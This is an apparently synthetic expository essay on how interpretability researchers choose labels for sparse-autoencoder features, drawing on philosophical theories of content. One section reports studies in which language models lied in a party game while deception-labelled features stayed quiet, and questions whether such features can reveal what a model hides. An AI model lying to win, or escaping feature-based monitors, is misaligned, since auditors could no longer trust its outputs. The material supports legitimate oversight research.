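# Choosing Descriptions of What Internal Features of Neural Networks Represent

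## Features, labels and what a description claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal activity of trained neural networks produces their outputs. Researchers look for features, which are parts of this activity that they can treat as single units, and give each one a short description, or label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", "errors in code" or "deception". The label is a claim about the feature's content, meaning what the feature stands for. Researchers have not agreed on what would make a label correct.

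### Activations, neurons and directions

A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Activations change with the input, while the network's weights stay fixed once training ends. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is a single number. Researchers say that a neuron fires when its activation is high.

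Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several different things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an older image classifier, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

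Researchers therefore often look at directions instead. In a layer with only two neurons, each state is a point on a plane, with one neuron giving the east–west position and the other the north–south position. How far north-east the point lies is given by a fixed mixture of both neurons, and a direction is a mixture of this kind. To measure how strongly a state points along a direction, researchers multiply each activation by the matching entry of the direction and add up the results. The arithmetic is the same with thousands of neurons.

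The usual explanation for why networks use mixtures is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features, each either on (1) or off (0), are stored in one number, h, equal to the first minus the second. If h is positive, the first feature is on; if it is negative, the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on at once, because h is then zero and both look absent. If each feature is on for one input in a hundred, independently of the other, both are on for one input in ten thousand. So a network can store many features with few errors as long as they are rare, but single neurons then take part in several of them.

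Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons that appear to respond to several features do not prove it. Shi and colleagues note that if two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with one on–off neuron that must predict which of four equally common tokens comes next. The average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one token and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the ambiguous neuron even without superposition.

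### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its job is to rewrite each list of activations, x, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction of length one, and each f is a number, zero or above, that measures how strongly its direction is present. The first half of the SAE computes the f's from x, and the second half adds up the directions. Training penalises both the squared difference between x and its reconstruction and the sum of the f's. The second penalty pushes most of the f's to zero, so the reconstruction for any one token uses only a handful of directions.

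Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million entries, of which roughly 65% were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

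This process produces a numbered entry, such as 34M/31164353, with a direction and a record of the inputs on which it fires. Neither penalty involves meaning, so a person, or now usually another language model, has to look at the entry and propose a description.

It is also safer to treat the dictionary's entries as candidate features. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. Shi and colleagues found that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting positions scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score therefore does not establish that the network itself uses the directions in the dictionary.

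### Vehicle and content

Researchers use the word "feature" for different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and components of circuits among them, and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), the philosopher Iwan Williams found a different confusion within single papers, where the word changes meaning. In a 2020 paper on image classifiers, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that "early layers contain features like edge or curve detectors", which are inside the network, but also described neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features, including heads", which are parts of the dog. A 2022 paper on superposition by Elhage and colleagues mostly used the word for properties such as the colour red, but sometimes for directions and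 neurons.

Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, and the content is what that state represents, such as an object, a property or a relation. On a map, for example, the blue line that represents a river is the vehicle, and the river is the content.

Distinguishing vehicles from content separates two research questions. The first is what the network represents, such as dogs or only fluffy-looking things. The second is which part of the network represents it, such as a single neuron in an early layer or a direction across thousands of neurons in a late one. An SAE provides candidate answers to the question about vehicles, while a label is an answer to the question about content. A researcher can be right about either and wrong about the other.

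Some current definitions blur the distinction between a feature and its label. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space whose activation predicts and causally affects the presence of some concept, so every feature has a concept by definition. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses "feature" for a unit of the SAE and treats its relation to human concepts as an open question. This second usage is the one people need when choosing a label, because it leaves the choice open.

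### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Feature 34M/31164353, from a model that is now several generations old, is the best-known feature in the field. Templeton and colleagues found that its strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It fired on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. It also fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. When the researchers set its activation to ten times the normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version with the feature turned up. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

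Anthropic has described the Golden Gate Bridge feature in more than one way. *Golden Gate Claude*, the page that announced the demonstration, calls it "the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge". *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published five months later, says it "responded to mentions of" the bridge. These are different claims, and at least five descriptions of the feature are worth considering.

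1. The bridge. The feature should fire on anything that picks out this one object, including photographs and phrases that avoid its name, and stay quiet on Golden Gate Park. The model would then have a single internal state that brings together many ways of referring to one thing.
2. The words "Golden Gate". Now the park should set it off as strongly as the bridge does, and a photograph with no writing in it should not. The feature would reveal something about the model's handling of vocabulary and nothing about bridges.
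3. San Francisco landmarks. Alcatraz should produce activations about as strong as the bridge does. The model would be grouping places by city and fame, and anyone who used the feature to detect talk of the bridge would get many false alarms.
4. Text about the bridge. Here the content is a property of a document, its topic, and not a structure in California. A story in which someone drives north out of San Francisco, with no bridge mentioned, might help to separate this from the first description, though a sceptic could reply that such a story is about the bridge by implication.
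5. A tendency to bring the bridge up. The activation should then forecast what the model is about to write. If the model reads an article on the bridge and must then answer an unrelated sum, the feature should be quiet during the answer.

The evidence from 2024 counts heavily against the label "the words 'Golden Gate'", because the feature also activates on pictures of the bridge. It also counts against "San Francisco landmarks", if we discount the weak activations. Templeton and colleagues suggest that these might reflect low confidence that the bridge is present, a response to related ideas, interference from overlapping directions, or imperfect training of the SAE. The label may also be slightly wrong. The same dictionary has separate entries for phrases containing "Golden Gate" and for landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square, but these don't establish that this feature represents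 the bridge, because they were labelled by the same methods.

It is harder to tell whether the feature represents the bridge, text about the bridge or a tendency to mention it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, consider the sceptical objection that any system that predicts text well will develop internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the text. Even a very specific correlation with the bridge therefore does not show that a feature is about the bridge. Their reply relies on the fact that forcing the feature to activate changes what the model writes, which shows that the feature is a working part of the system. This answers the charge that the feature correlates with the bridge but has no effect. It does less to separate the three descriptions, since a model would also mention the bridge if its tendency to do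 so had been turned up.

The fifth description also differs in kind from the others, because it names a tendency of the model, and Williams's definition of content covers only things external to the model. Someone who prefers this description may be denying that the feature has content in Williams's sense and treating it as a switch.

People who agree that a feature represents "the bridge" may still be making claims of different strengths. Shi and colleagues distinguish six. The weakest is that some method can extract information about the bridge from the activations. Stronger claims are that researchers have found the right direction and that changing it alters behaviour through the expected mechanism. The strongest is that the account predicts the results of experiments it was not fitted to. A feature can fit its description perfectly and still play no part in the network's computation.

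### Three sources of uncertainty

Doubt about a label can come from a shortage of evidence. Testing more inputs will settle whether the feature responds to Alcatraz at half strength or a twentieth. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate about a thousand activating examples to test whether the bridge was present when the feature fired. They had no rigorous way to test the converse, whether the feature fires whenever the bridge is present, because it is hard to collect an unbiased sample of texts on a subject.

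Other doubts would remain even if researchers knew the feature's activation on every possible input and the result of every possible change to it. They could still disagree about whether it represents the bridge or text about the bridge, because they could disagree about which of those facts determine what it represents. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) pose the general question of what makes a state represent cats and not dogs or cat-shaped things. Philosophers have several competing answers, known as theories of content, and none is generally accepted.

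Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use concepts that have no natural human description, and remark that few researchers have studied them. Templeton and colleagues' "transit infrastructure" feature may be a mild case. It fires on trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges, but also on wormholes, and weakly on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts. English has no everyday word for that collection. "Transit infrastructure" is the nearest phrase, but a reader who saw only that label would not guess that the feature also fires on wormholes.

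### What depends on the label

Labelling errors matter more now that companies use labelled features in safety work. In 2026 Anthropic reported an audit of its Claude Mythos Preview model that searched training transcripts for unusually strong activity in features tied to concepts such as deception. The reviewers had to discard groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it. A feature labelled "deception" may therefore be active when a model deceives someone, reads about a fraud or writes a spy story. Templeton and colleagues warned in 2024 that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

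The opposite failure, a feature that stays inactive during a lie, would be worse for an auditor. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put 38 models into a party game in which lying about one's secret role was the easiest way to win, and every model lied at least once. In the Gemma model they inspected, features with machine-written labels such as "deception and betrayal" were mostly inactive during the lies. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning deception-labelled features fully down or fully up did not stop the lying, whereas adjusting a feature for bananas did stop talk of bananas. The study is preliminary, with as few as two trials for some models, and DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues accept that the SAE, not the labels, may be at fault. It is also unclear whether a model playing an assigned part in a game is deceiving anyone in the standard philosophical sense, which Williams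 and colleagues give as intentionally causing a false belief.

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) used the same Llama model and features from the same supplier, the interpretability company Goodfire, but got a very different result. Turning down features labelled as related to deception and role-play made the model affirm that it was conscious in nearly every trial, and turning them up largely stopped it. If the labels are right, the model's usual denials begin to look like concealment. If the features represent something else, such as playing a part, the experiment has no such implication. The study offers some support for its labels, since the model scored 0.44 for truthfulness on factual questions with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up. But DeLeeuw and colleagues could not stop plain lies using features with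 similar labels, so the label "deception" does not yet justify conclusions about what a model is hiding.

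## How cognitive scientists decide what a state represents

Neuroscientists and psychologists faced the labelling problem long before interpretability researchers did. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives several examples. One is whether mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches someone else act, represent the other agent's goal or only the movement. Another is whether infants represent other people's beliefs or just track their behaviour.

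As with features in a network, more data alone may not settle such disputes, and researchers also need a theory of content. Philosophers judge these theories by two standards that are surprisingly hard to meet at once. A theory should allow for misrepresentation, where a state occurs even though what it represents is absent. It should also give reasonably definite answers, because a theory would be useless if it implied that every state represents everything the system has ever encountered.

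### The frog and the fly

The standard test case is a frog that catches flies. Cells in its visual system fire when something small and dark moves past, and the frog shoots out its tongue. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, divides an idealised version of the process into steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. A dark speck crosses the frog's field of view.
2. The speck casts an image on the retina.
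3. A cell fires. Which cell it is depends on where the speck is.
4. The frog turns its head and shoots out its tongue.
5. The tongue catches the speck, which turns out to be an insect.
6. The frog digests the insect and is a little more likely to survive and breed.

The usual candidates for what the firing at step 3 represents are a small dark moving thing, a fly, and food. The choice matters when someone flicks a pellet past the frog and the frog snaps at it. The firing misrepresents the pellet if it represents a fly or food, but it is accurate if it represents a small dark moving thing, even though the frog gets no food.

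Pellets also create what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Because they make the cell fire too, we could say that it represents "fly or pellet". If we added everything else that ever sets it off, the cell could never misrepresent anything. We also have to choose between near and distant causes, because the cell responds to the insect only through light and an image on the retina, and any of these could be the content. Even if we choose the insect, the cell could represent it as a fly, a meal, or a dark speck. If the facts do not settle which candidate is right, the content is indeterminate.

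### Information and causes

The simplest rule is the information criterion, under which a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave it a strict form in 1981. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a state indicates a condition, in Dretske's sense, only if the condition holds and has a probability of one given the state, assuming suitable background circumstances. This suits natural signs such as tree rings. Where trees add one ring a year, forty-two rings indicate that a tree is forty-two years old. But a state cannot indicate a condition that does not hold, so under this rule it can never misrepresent anything. The frog's cell sometimes fires at pellets, so it does not indicate flies. At most it indicates that something small, dark and moving is nearby.

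Relaxing the rule brings back the disjunction problem. Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (2022) presents this as a dilemma for Dretske. If a state must correlate perfectly with its content while the animal is learning, the content is fairly definite, but the theory then wrongly implies that animals make no mistakes during learning. If a weaker correlation is enough, the same state correlates to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey and dark specks, and we have no reason to pick one of them as its content.

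We also can't determine what a state represents by picking its strongest correlation. As Shea points out, a brain state usually correlates most strongly with other brain states. This method would also unfairly favor disjunctions, because a bird is always at least as likely to be "an eagle or a crow" as to be an eagle. And an animal may do well to rely on a state that correlates only weakly with the presence of a predator.

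Jerry Fodor tried to explain what a state represents by what causes it. On the crudest causal theory, a state represents cats if only cats cause it. Suppose that Joan glimpses a small fox and takes it for a cat. A fox has now caused the state, so its content becomes "cat or small fox", and the theory no longer counts Joan as mistaken. Fodor's remedy was to ask which causal link depends on which. Foxes cause Joan's cat-thoughts only because cats do. If cats stopped causing them, foxes would stop too, but cats could still cause them if foxes stopped, so the thoughts are about cats. The remedy is less satisfying for the frog. Flies make the cell fire only because they are small, dark and moving, so the content is "small dark moving thing". But small dark things make it fire only by casting images on the retina, so by the same reasoning the content could be the retinal image.

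Dretske later added functions to his information-based theory, so that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. His example was a kind of ocean bacterium whose tiny internal magnets steer it down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead the bacterium up to its death. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this looks like natural misrepresentation only if the magnets have the function of indicating low-oxygen sediment. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they worked perfectly. Dretske first answered that only creatures that can learn new ways to detect the same distant thing have states with definite contents, because no fixed list of immediate causes could then serve as a rival content. This requirement would exclude innate senses, presumably including the frog's, and Dretske later seems to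 have dropped it as a general condition.

### Functions and natural selection

Teleosemantic theories base a state's content on its function. They usually take a trait's function to be whatever natural selection favoured the trait for doing. A damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood, and a state can likewise have the function of corresponding to something but fail to do so. Proponents disagree about which part of the selection history matters.

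Ruth Millikan argues that what a state represents depends on the part of the system that uses it. The state represents whatever had to be true for that use to help the animal's ancestors when it did. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive. Diving is useful only if there is danger, so the slap represents danger even if many slaps are false alarms. A strict correlation theory gets this case wrong. In the frog, the user is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue. Shooting out the tongue helped ancestral frogs when there was food in the right place, so the cell represents food there, and its response to a pellet is an error.

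Paul Pietroski invented a creature called the kimu to show that Millikan's theory can go wrong. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, which keeps them away from snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it protects them in this way. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore represents the absence of snorfs. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts the result and replies that a state need not be caused by what it represents. Otherwise, no tortoise could represent food, because nutritional value is invisible.

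Karen Neander asks instead what natural selection favoured the sensory system for responding to. A frog's eyes can respond to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, and responding to those features helped ancestral frogs. So the cell represents something small, dark and moving, and the kimu's state represents red. To explain why the cell doesn't represent a nearer cause, such as light on the retina, Neander adds that the visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. On this account, responding to the pellet is not an error, but errors are still possible. For example, a frog with a damaged thalamus, a relay station in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

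Neander argues that the contents she assigns are the ones scientists need to explain how vision works. Shea objects that these contents are poor at explaining failure. If a toad moves to a place full of small dark things that are not flies, it will go hungry, and saying that it correctly represents small dark things does not explain why. It seems to me that Neander is explaining how the animal detects prey, while Shea is explaining why its behaviour succeeds or fails, which is one reason the argument has lasted so long.

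Both theories make content depend on history. In a thought experiment by Donald Davidson, particles collide by chance and form Swampman, an exact copy of Davidson. Swampman would talk and act just like Davidson but has no evolutionary past or education, so on standard teleosemantic theories none of Swampman's states represents anything. Many people find this absurd. Some defenders reply that content is like species membership, which also depends on ancestry. The objection also matters for artificial networks, whose history is their training.

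### Task functions and exploitable correlations

Shea's theory combines correlation with function and does not require a separate part of the system that uses the state. It begins with task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and that evolution, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival has stabilised. The next step is to look for correlations that the system could exploit. A correlation between an internal state F and an outside condition G is exploitable if P(G | F) differs from P(G) for a single underlying reason. Having a single reason allows the correlation to extend to new cases. For example, someone who has never seen a tree with forty-two rings can still work out its age.

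A state can still have many exploitable correlations. According to Shea, the state represents the condition whose correlation with it explains the system's success without help from a further correlation. Shea illustrates this with a toy robot that moves along a workbench until it reaches a charger. One component, r, correlates with the robot's position, and another, t, correlates with the charger's position. A third computes t − r, which sets the robot's speed. Suppose a lamp stands at one end of the bench, so r also correlates with brightness. Brightness explains how the robot finds the charger only if we add that brightness correlates with position. Position explains this directly, so r represents position.

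By the same reasoning, the frog's cell represents a nutritious flying object at a particular place. The correlation between the cell and small dark things explains how frogs feed themselves only if we add that such things are usually nutritious. Shea admits that "flying insect" would describe what the cell represents about as well, and does not think such a simple mechanism distinguishes between the two.

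The cause of a correlation need not be the content. In another of Shea's examples, a frog spawns in small pools of water, which in its forest occur almost only inside pitcher plants. The frog finds these pools by the look and smell of the plants. The cues go together because the plant is present, but spawning succeeds if there is water, with or without a plant, so Shea's theory gives "water" as the content.

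Some critics think Shea's conditions for representation are too permissive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a plant that closes its flowers in response to either temperature or light counts as producing that outcome robustly, if only minimally. The plant would still have to meet the other conditions.

### Structural correspondence and inferential role

Some representations seem to work like maps, in that relations between their parts mirror relations between the things they represent. The best-known biological case is the rat's hippocampus, where individual cells fire when the rat is in particular places. Cells for neighbouring places also tend to activate together, so the pattern of joint activity mirrors distances on the ground. The rat can reuse this pattern to work out a short route while standing still, when the cells no longer correlate with its location. An account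 based on structural correspondence explains this well, but on its own it would count far too many things as representations, because similar structures are easy to find. Shea therefore counts only the correspondences that a system exploits in performing its task. In the frog, a correspondence between cells and directions could explain how the cells represent where something is, but not whether it is a fly or a speck.

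According to inferential role theories, a state gets its content from the states that lead to it and the conclusions that follow from it. This works best for logical words. Someone understands "and" if they infer "A and B" from A together with B, and infer both A and B from "A and B". It is much harder to say which inferences determine the content of "dog". If all of them do, two people who disagree about whether dogs bite have different concepts of a dog, and every change of mind alters the content of everything else. Shea notes that philosophers have struggled to find a smaller set of inferences that most users of a concept share and that still distinguishes it from other concepts. The frog's cell leads to a snap of the tongue and not much else, so there are hardly any inferences that could determine its content.

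### How much indeterminacy to accept

Philosophers have proposed other contents for the frog's cell. Nicholas Agar includes every property that helped the mechanism spread, which gives "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez prefers the natural kind that explains why these properties occur together, which gives something like "fly". The answers differ on whether the cell's response to the pellet is an error.

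| Theory | What the frog's cell represents | Is snapping at a pellet an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske's strict indication | At most, something small, dark and moving | No |
| Fodor's causal dependence | Something small, dark and moving, or an image on the retina | No |
| Millikan | Food | Yes |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Shea | A nutritious flying object, or a flying insect | Yes |
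| Agar | Small, dark, moving food | Yes |
| Martínez | A fly | Yes |

Bergman argues that philosophers should stop looking for a single right answer to what the frog's cell represents. The cell meets the conditions for several contents, and each describes one respect in which a present episode can resemble the episodes that kept the frog's ancestors alive. Correctness therefore comes in degrees and can differ from one respect to another. When a pellet goes by, the cell's response is correct in that there is a speck and incorrect in that there is no insect.

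Some descriptions are still wrong. The cell does not represent that Neil Armstrong walked on the moon, because that played no part in the cell's history. But "speck" and "insect" are compatible, and Bergman thinks that together they describe what the cell represents more fully than either does alone. The cell is a better sign of specks than of insects, while the frog's behaviour makes more sense if an insect is there. Researchers tend to say "speck" when they study how the frog processes visual information and "insect" when they study how it survives.

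In its basic form, Bergman's proposal also allows "image on the retina" as a content, which hardly anyone finds plausible. He leaves open whether to accept this or tighten the theory. He has also given up an earlier argument that the frog's cell is indeterminate in the way that vague words such as "tall" are. The cell definitely meets the conditions for several contents, whereas it is unclear whether any exact height meets the condition for "tall".

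I think Bergman is right about the frog, but that is a weak reason to leave the label of a complicated feature open. Shea expects indeterminacy to shrink as systems gain more interacting parts, because the content of each part has to make sense alongside the contents of the others. Buckner gives a different reason why sophisticated systems may have more definite contents. On Buckner's theory, a state represents whatever the system would come to track better over time by correcting its own prediction errors. An animal that learns from its errors to ignore pellets more plausibly represents insects than one that keeps snapping at the pellets.

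### Harding's three criteria

The theories above offer little guidance on how to test a claim about a particular network. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turns conditions for representation that many philosophers accept into experiments on language models.

The set-up has four parts. A system S performs a task D, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. For each input s, the earlier layers produce a list of activations, h(s), and the later layers turn this into an output. The activations for all the inputs together form a pattern, h(D). Z is a property of the inputs with a finite set of possible values, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. In Harding's account, h(D) represents Z if three criteria hold:

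- Information: h(D) bears information about Z.
- Use: S uses this information to perform D.
- Misrepresentation: for some input s in D, it is possible in principle for h(s) to misrepresent Z.

She offers these as building blocks for a theory of content, not as a complete theory, and says they do little to make contents determinate.

Researchers can test for information with a probing classifier, or probe. This is a small model that they train to predict the value of Z from the activations and then test on new inputs. The quantity of interest is the mutual information between the property and the activations:

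I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before we look at the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the words are nouns and half are verbs, the initial uncertainty is one bit. The probe's expected prediction error (cross-entropy loss) cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty. So if the probe's expected error is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether a word is a noun.

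A powerful probe can succeed by learning the task itself. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed giving each word a random label and training a probe of the same design to predict those labels. The labels follow no rule, so a probe that succeeds must be memorising them. Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is available.

To test for use, a researcher changes the activations so that they carry less information about Z and checks whether the output gets worse. Ideally the change would remove the information in the form the later layers use, but nobody knows what that form is. Harding therefore requires that the change make every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for the later layers less certain about Z. As a control, she also requires that probes for every other property give nearly the same predictions as before.

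The output must also get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model is continuing "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about number changes both probabilities to 50%, this is evidence that the model was using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its performance may be worse, but it still represents the subject as singular.

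To test for misrepresentation, a researcher moves the activations towards the true value of the property. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects the model has represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher adjusts the activations until the probes read "noun", without changing the probes' other readings. If the model then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the activations had misrepresented the word. If the network had no representation of nouns and verbs, there would be no information to correct.

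### The trouble with null-space projection

Real experiments are most likely to fall short on the control condition. Harding examines iterative null-space projection, a method for removing a property from activations. Researchers train a linear probe for the property, then remove the activations' components along the directions the probe uses, so that the probe can no longer distinguish the property's values. They repeat this with a new probe trained on the remaining activations until no linear probe can predict the property.

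Harding argues that there is no reason to expect projection to leave other properties alone. Suppose, for example, that each activation list has two numbers. A probe for whether a noun is plural outputs the first number, and a probe for whether it is the subject of the sentence outputs the sum of both. On the activations (3, 1), the probes output 3 and 4. Projection sets the first number to zero, which leaves (0, 1), and the outputs fall to 0 and 1. If the model now produces the wrong verb, the cause may be lost information about whether the noun was plural or about which noun was the subject, so the experiment cannot separate the hypothesised property from the confounding one.

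Projecting out the direction for one property interferes with another whenever their directions are not at right angles. The directions cannot all be at right angles if there are more properties than dimensions, which is normal in language models according to the superposition hypothesis. Projection is also stronger than the test requires, because it removes all the information the probe uses to predict the property, when making the prediction modestly less certain would be enough. It may still leave some information behind, because a non-linear probe can sometimes recover the property afterwards.

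Harding nevertheless thinks that the method gives coarse-grained evidence of use. Researchers can improve on it by using inputs that have one property but not the other, or by comparing the effect with that of a random projection of the same size. If two properties are so closely correlated in the training data that nobody can change one without the other, she allows that there may be no fact about which one the network represents. The frog raises the same problem, but here researchers can test experimentally whether it arises.

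### Yetman's objections

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) proposes a similar account without a task or misrepresentation criterion. An internal state represents a feature of the world or the input if four conditions hold: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman claims only that these conditions are jointly sufficient.

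Yetman objects that tying representation to tasks makes it too narrow. If someone has a map of Toronto, that should explain how they get between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. A claim of the form "the network represents Z in task D" does not explain what the network does in other tasks.

This is a fair point about what we want from a representation, but Harding's D can be as broad as a researcher likes. Keeping D in the statement stops people from claiming more than they have tested. For example, the deception labels that DeLeeuw and colleagues examined did not carry over to their party game. Researchers have to find out whether a feature represents something across many situations or only in a particular one.

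The objection to the misrepresentation criterion is that a representation's accuracy does not determine whether its user succeeds. Someone with an accurate map will reliably get lost if they misalign it with the compass, while someone whose map is right only about the highways will do perfectly well if they stay on them. Yetman concludes that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own, so the possibility of error need not be among the criteria, and adds that knowledge is a kind of representation that cannot be false.

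The map examples do count against the 2023 version of Harding's paper, in which misrepresentation is what explains a model's failure on an input. In the revised version, misrepresentation is only one source of failure, and it usually makes performance worse. The criterion itself requires only that error be possible, and the highway map meets it because it is wrong about the side streets whether or not anyone drives there. Knowledge is not a clear counterexample either, because the kind of state that counts as knowledge when things go well can be a false belief when they don't.

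The disjunction problem is the stronger reason for keeping the criterion. The frog's cell carries information about flies, food and specks, and the frog's snapping is robust behaviour related to all three, so as far as I can see, Yetman's conditions make the cell a representation of each. That may be acceptable to Yetman, who wants to establish that language models have representations and stays neutral about what they represent. It is less helpful to someone choosing a label, who has to ask which inputs would count as mistakes.

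### What neuroscientists do in practice

Much of neuroscience relies on the information criterion. Researchers map a cell's receptive field by finding which stimuli, and in which part of the visual field, make it fire. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did this in 1962 for cells that respond to edges. In decoding studies, researchers look for patterns of activity across a brain region that correlate with the type of stimulus or task, much as a probe does in a network. Shea observes that neuroscientists treat stronger correlations as better evidence, usually look for correlations with things outside the body, and often assume without saying so that only information the brain uses is relevant. For example, differences in timing between cells may carry a lot of information, but that information is relevant only if other cells can detect the differences.

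Some studies come closer to meeting all the criteria. In one kind of brain-imaging experiment, people choose repeatedly between pairs of images whose chances of giving a reward keep changing. Researchers propose several algorithms that could produce the observed choices. Each algorithm has to compute particular quantities, such as the expected reward or how far the last reward differed from it. The researchers then look for brain areas whose activity rises and falls with these quantities from trial to trial, and favour the algorithm that best fits both the choices and the scans. Like Shea's theory, this method ties content to task performance. But the evidence that the brain uses these quantities is still indirect, because the researchers don't change the activity to see what happens.

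Lesion studies test whether a part of the brain matters for behaviour. They are an imprecise test of what it represents, because damage removes everything the tissue carried and so violates Harding's control condition much more severely than null-space projection does. A frog with a damaged thalamus snaps at hands, which suggests that the region helps to restrict snapping to suitable targets, but does not establish whether the region represents prey, size or danger.

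None of these methods can test for misrepresentation without trials on which the animal gets the stimulus wrong. On those trials, researchers can check whether the cell's activity matches what was there or what the animal took to be there.

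## Whether those criteria apply to trained networks

Philosophers developed these theories for animals, which sense their surroundings and descend from ancestors that survived. Language models have no such ancestors, and most of what they learn comes from text that people wrote. If these differences mean that features can represent only words, labels such as "Golden Gate Bridge" are wrong, however well they fit the inputs.

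*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, distinguishes three options. The best existing theories might apply to current AI systems as they stand, they might apply only after important changes, or AI systems might need substantially different theories. It treats the first as unpromising and the other two as worth pursuing, despite serious problems with both.

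### Applying the theories unchanged

Most of these theories require a state both to carry information about the world and to have the function of doing so. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* gives reasons to doubt that trained networks meet either requirement. Almost all the systems researchers study are software without a body, and their training data, including photographs, are human-made representations, so they lack the direct causal link to the world that an eye provides. They also do not evolve by natural selection, and it is unclear whether their training is genuine learning, or at least the kind of learning that can give a state a function.

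Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they argue that language models meet five conditions drawn from different theories. Internal states must carry information about the world, help to cause the system's behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from a process of selection.

The main example in Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". The lists included neither the rules nor any picture of a board, but probes could read from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. They report that changing the activations to "flip" a square also changed the model's next move to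 one that was legal on the altered board. The researchers had left out of the training data all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and the model played equally well in those games.

This is good evidence that a network can build an internal model of something it was never shown. But Othello is an unusually easy case, because a list of moves determines where the pieces are. Sentences about Paris don't determine the facts about Paris, because some of them are fiction, jokes or mistakes. Also, much of the evidence for the different conditions comes from different systems. For example, as evidence of mirrored structure, Goldstein and Levinstein cite a test in which GPT-3 was given the numerical codes for various reds and then inferred the codes for blues. To label a particular feature, we would need evidence that this feature meets the conditions.

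### Content that arrives through text

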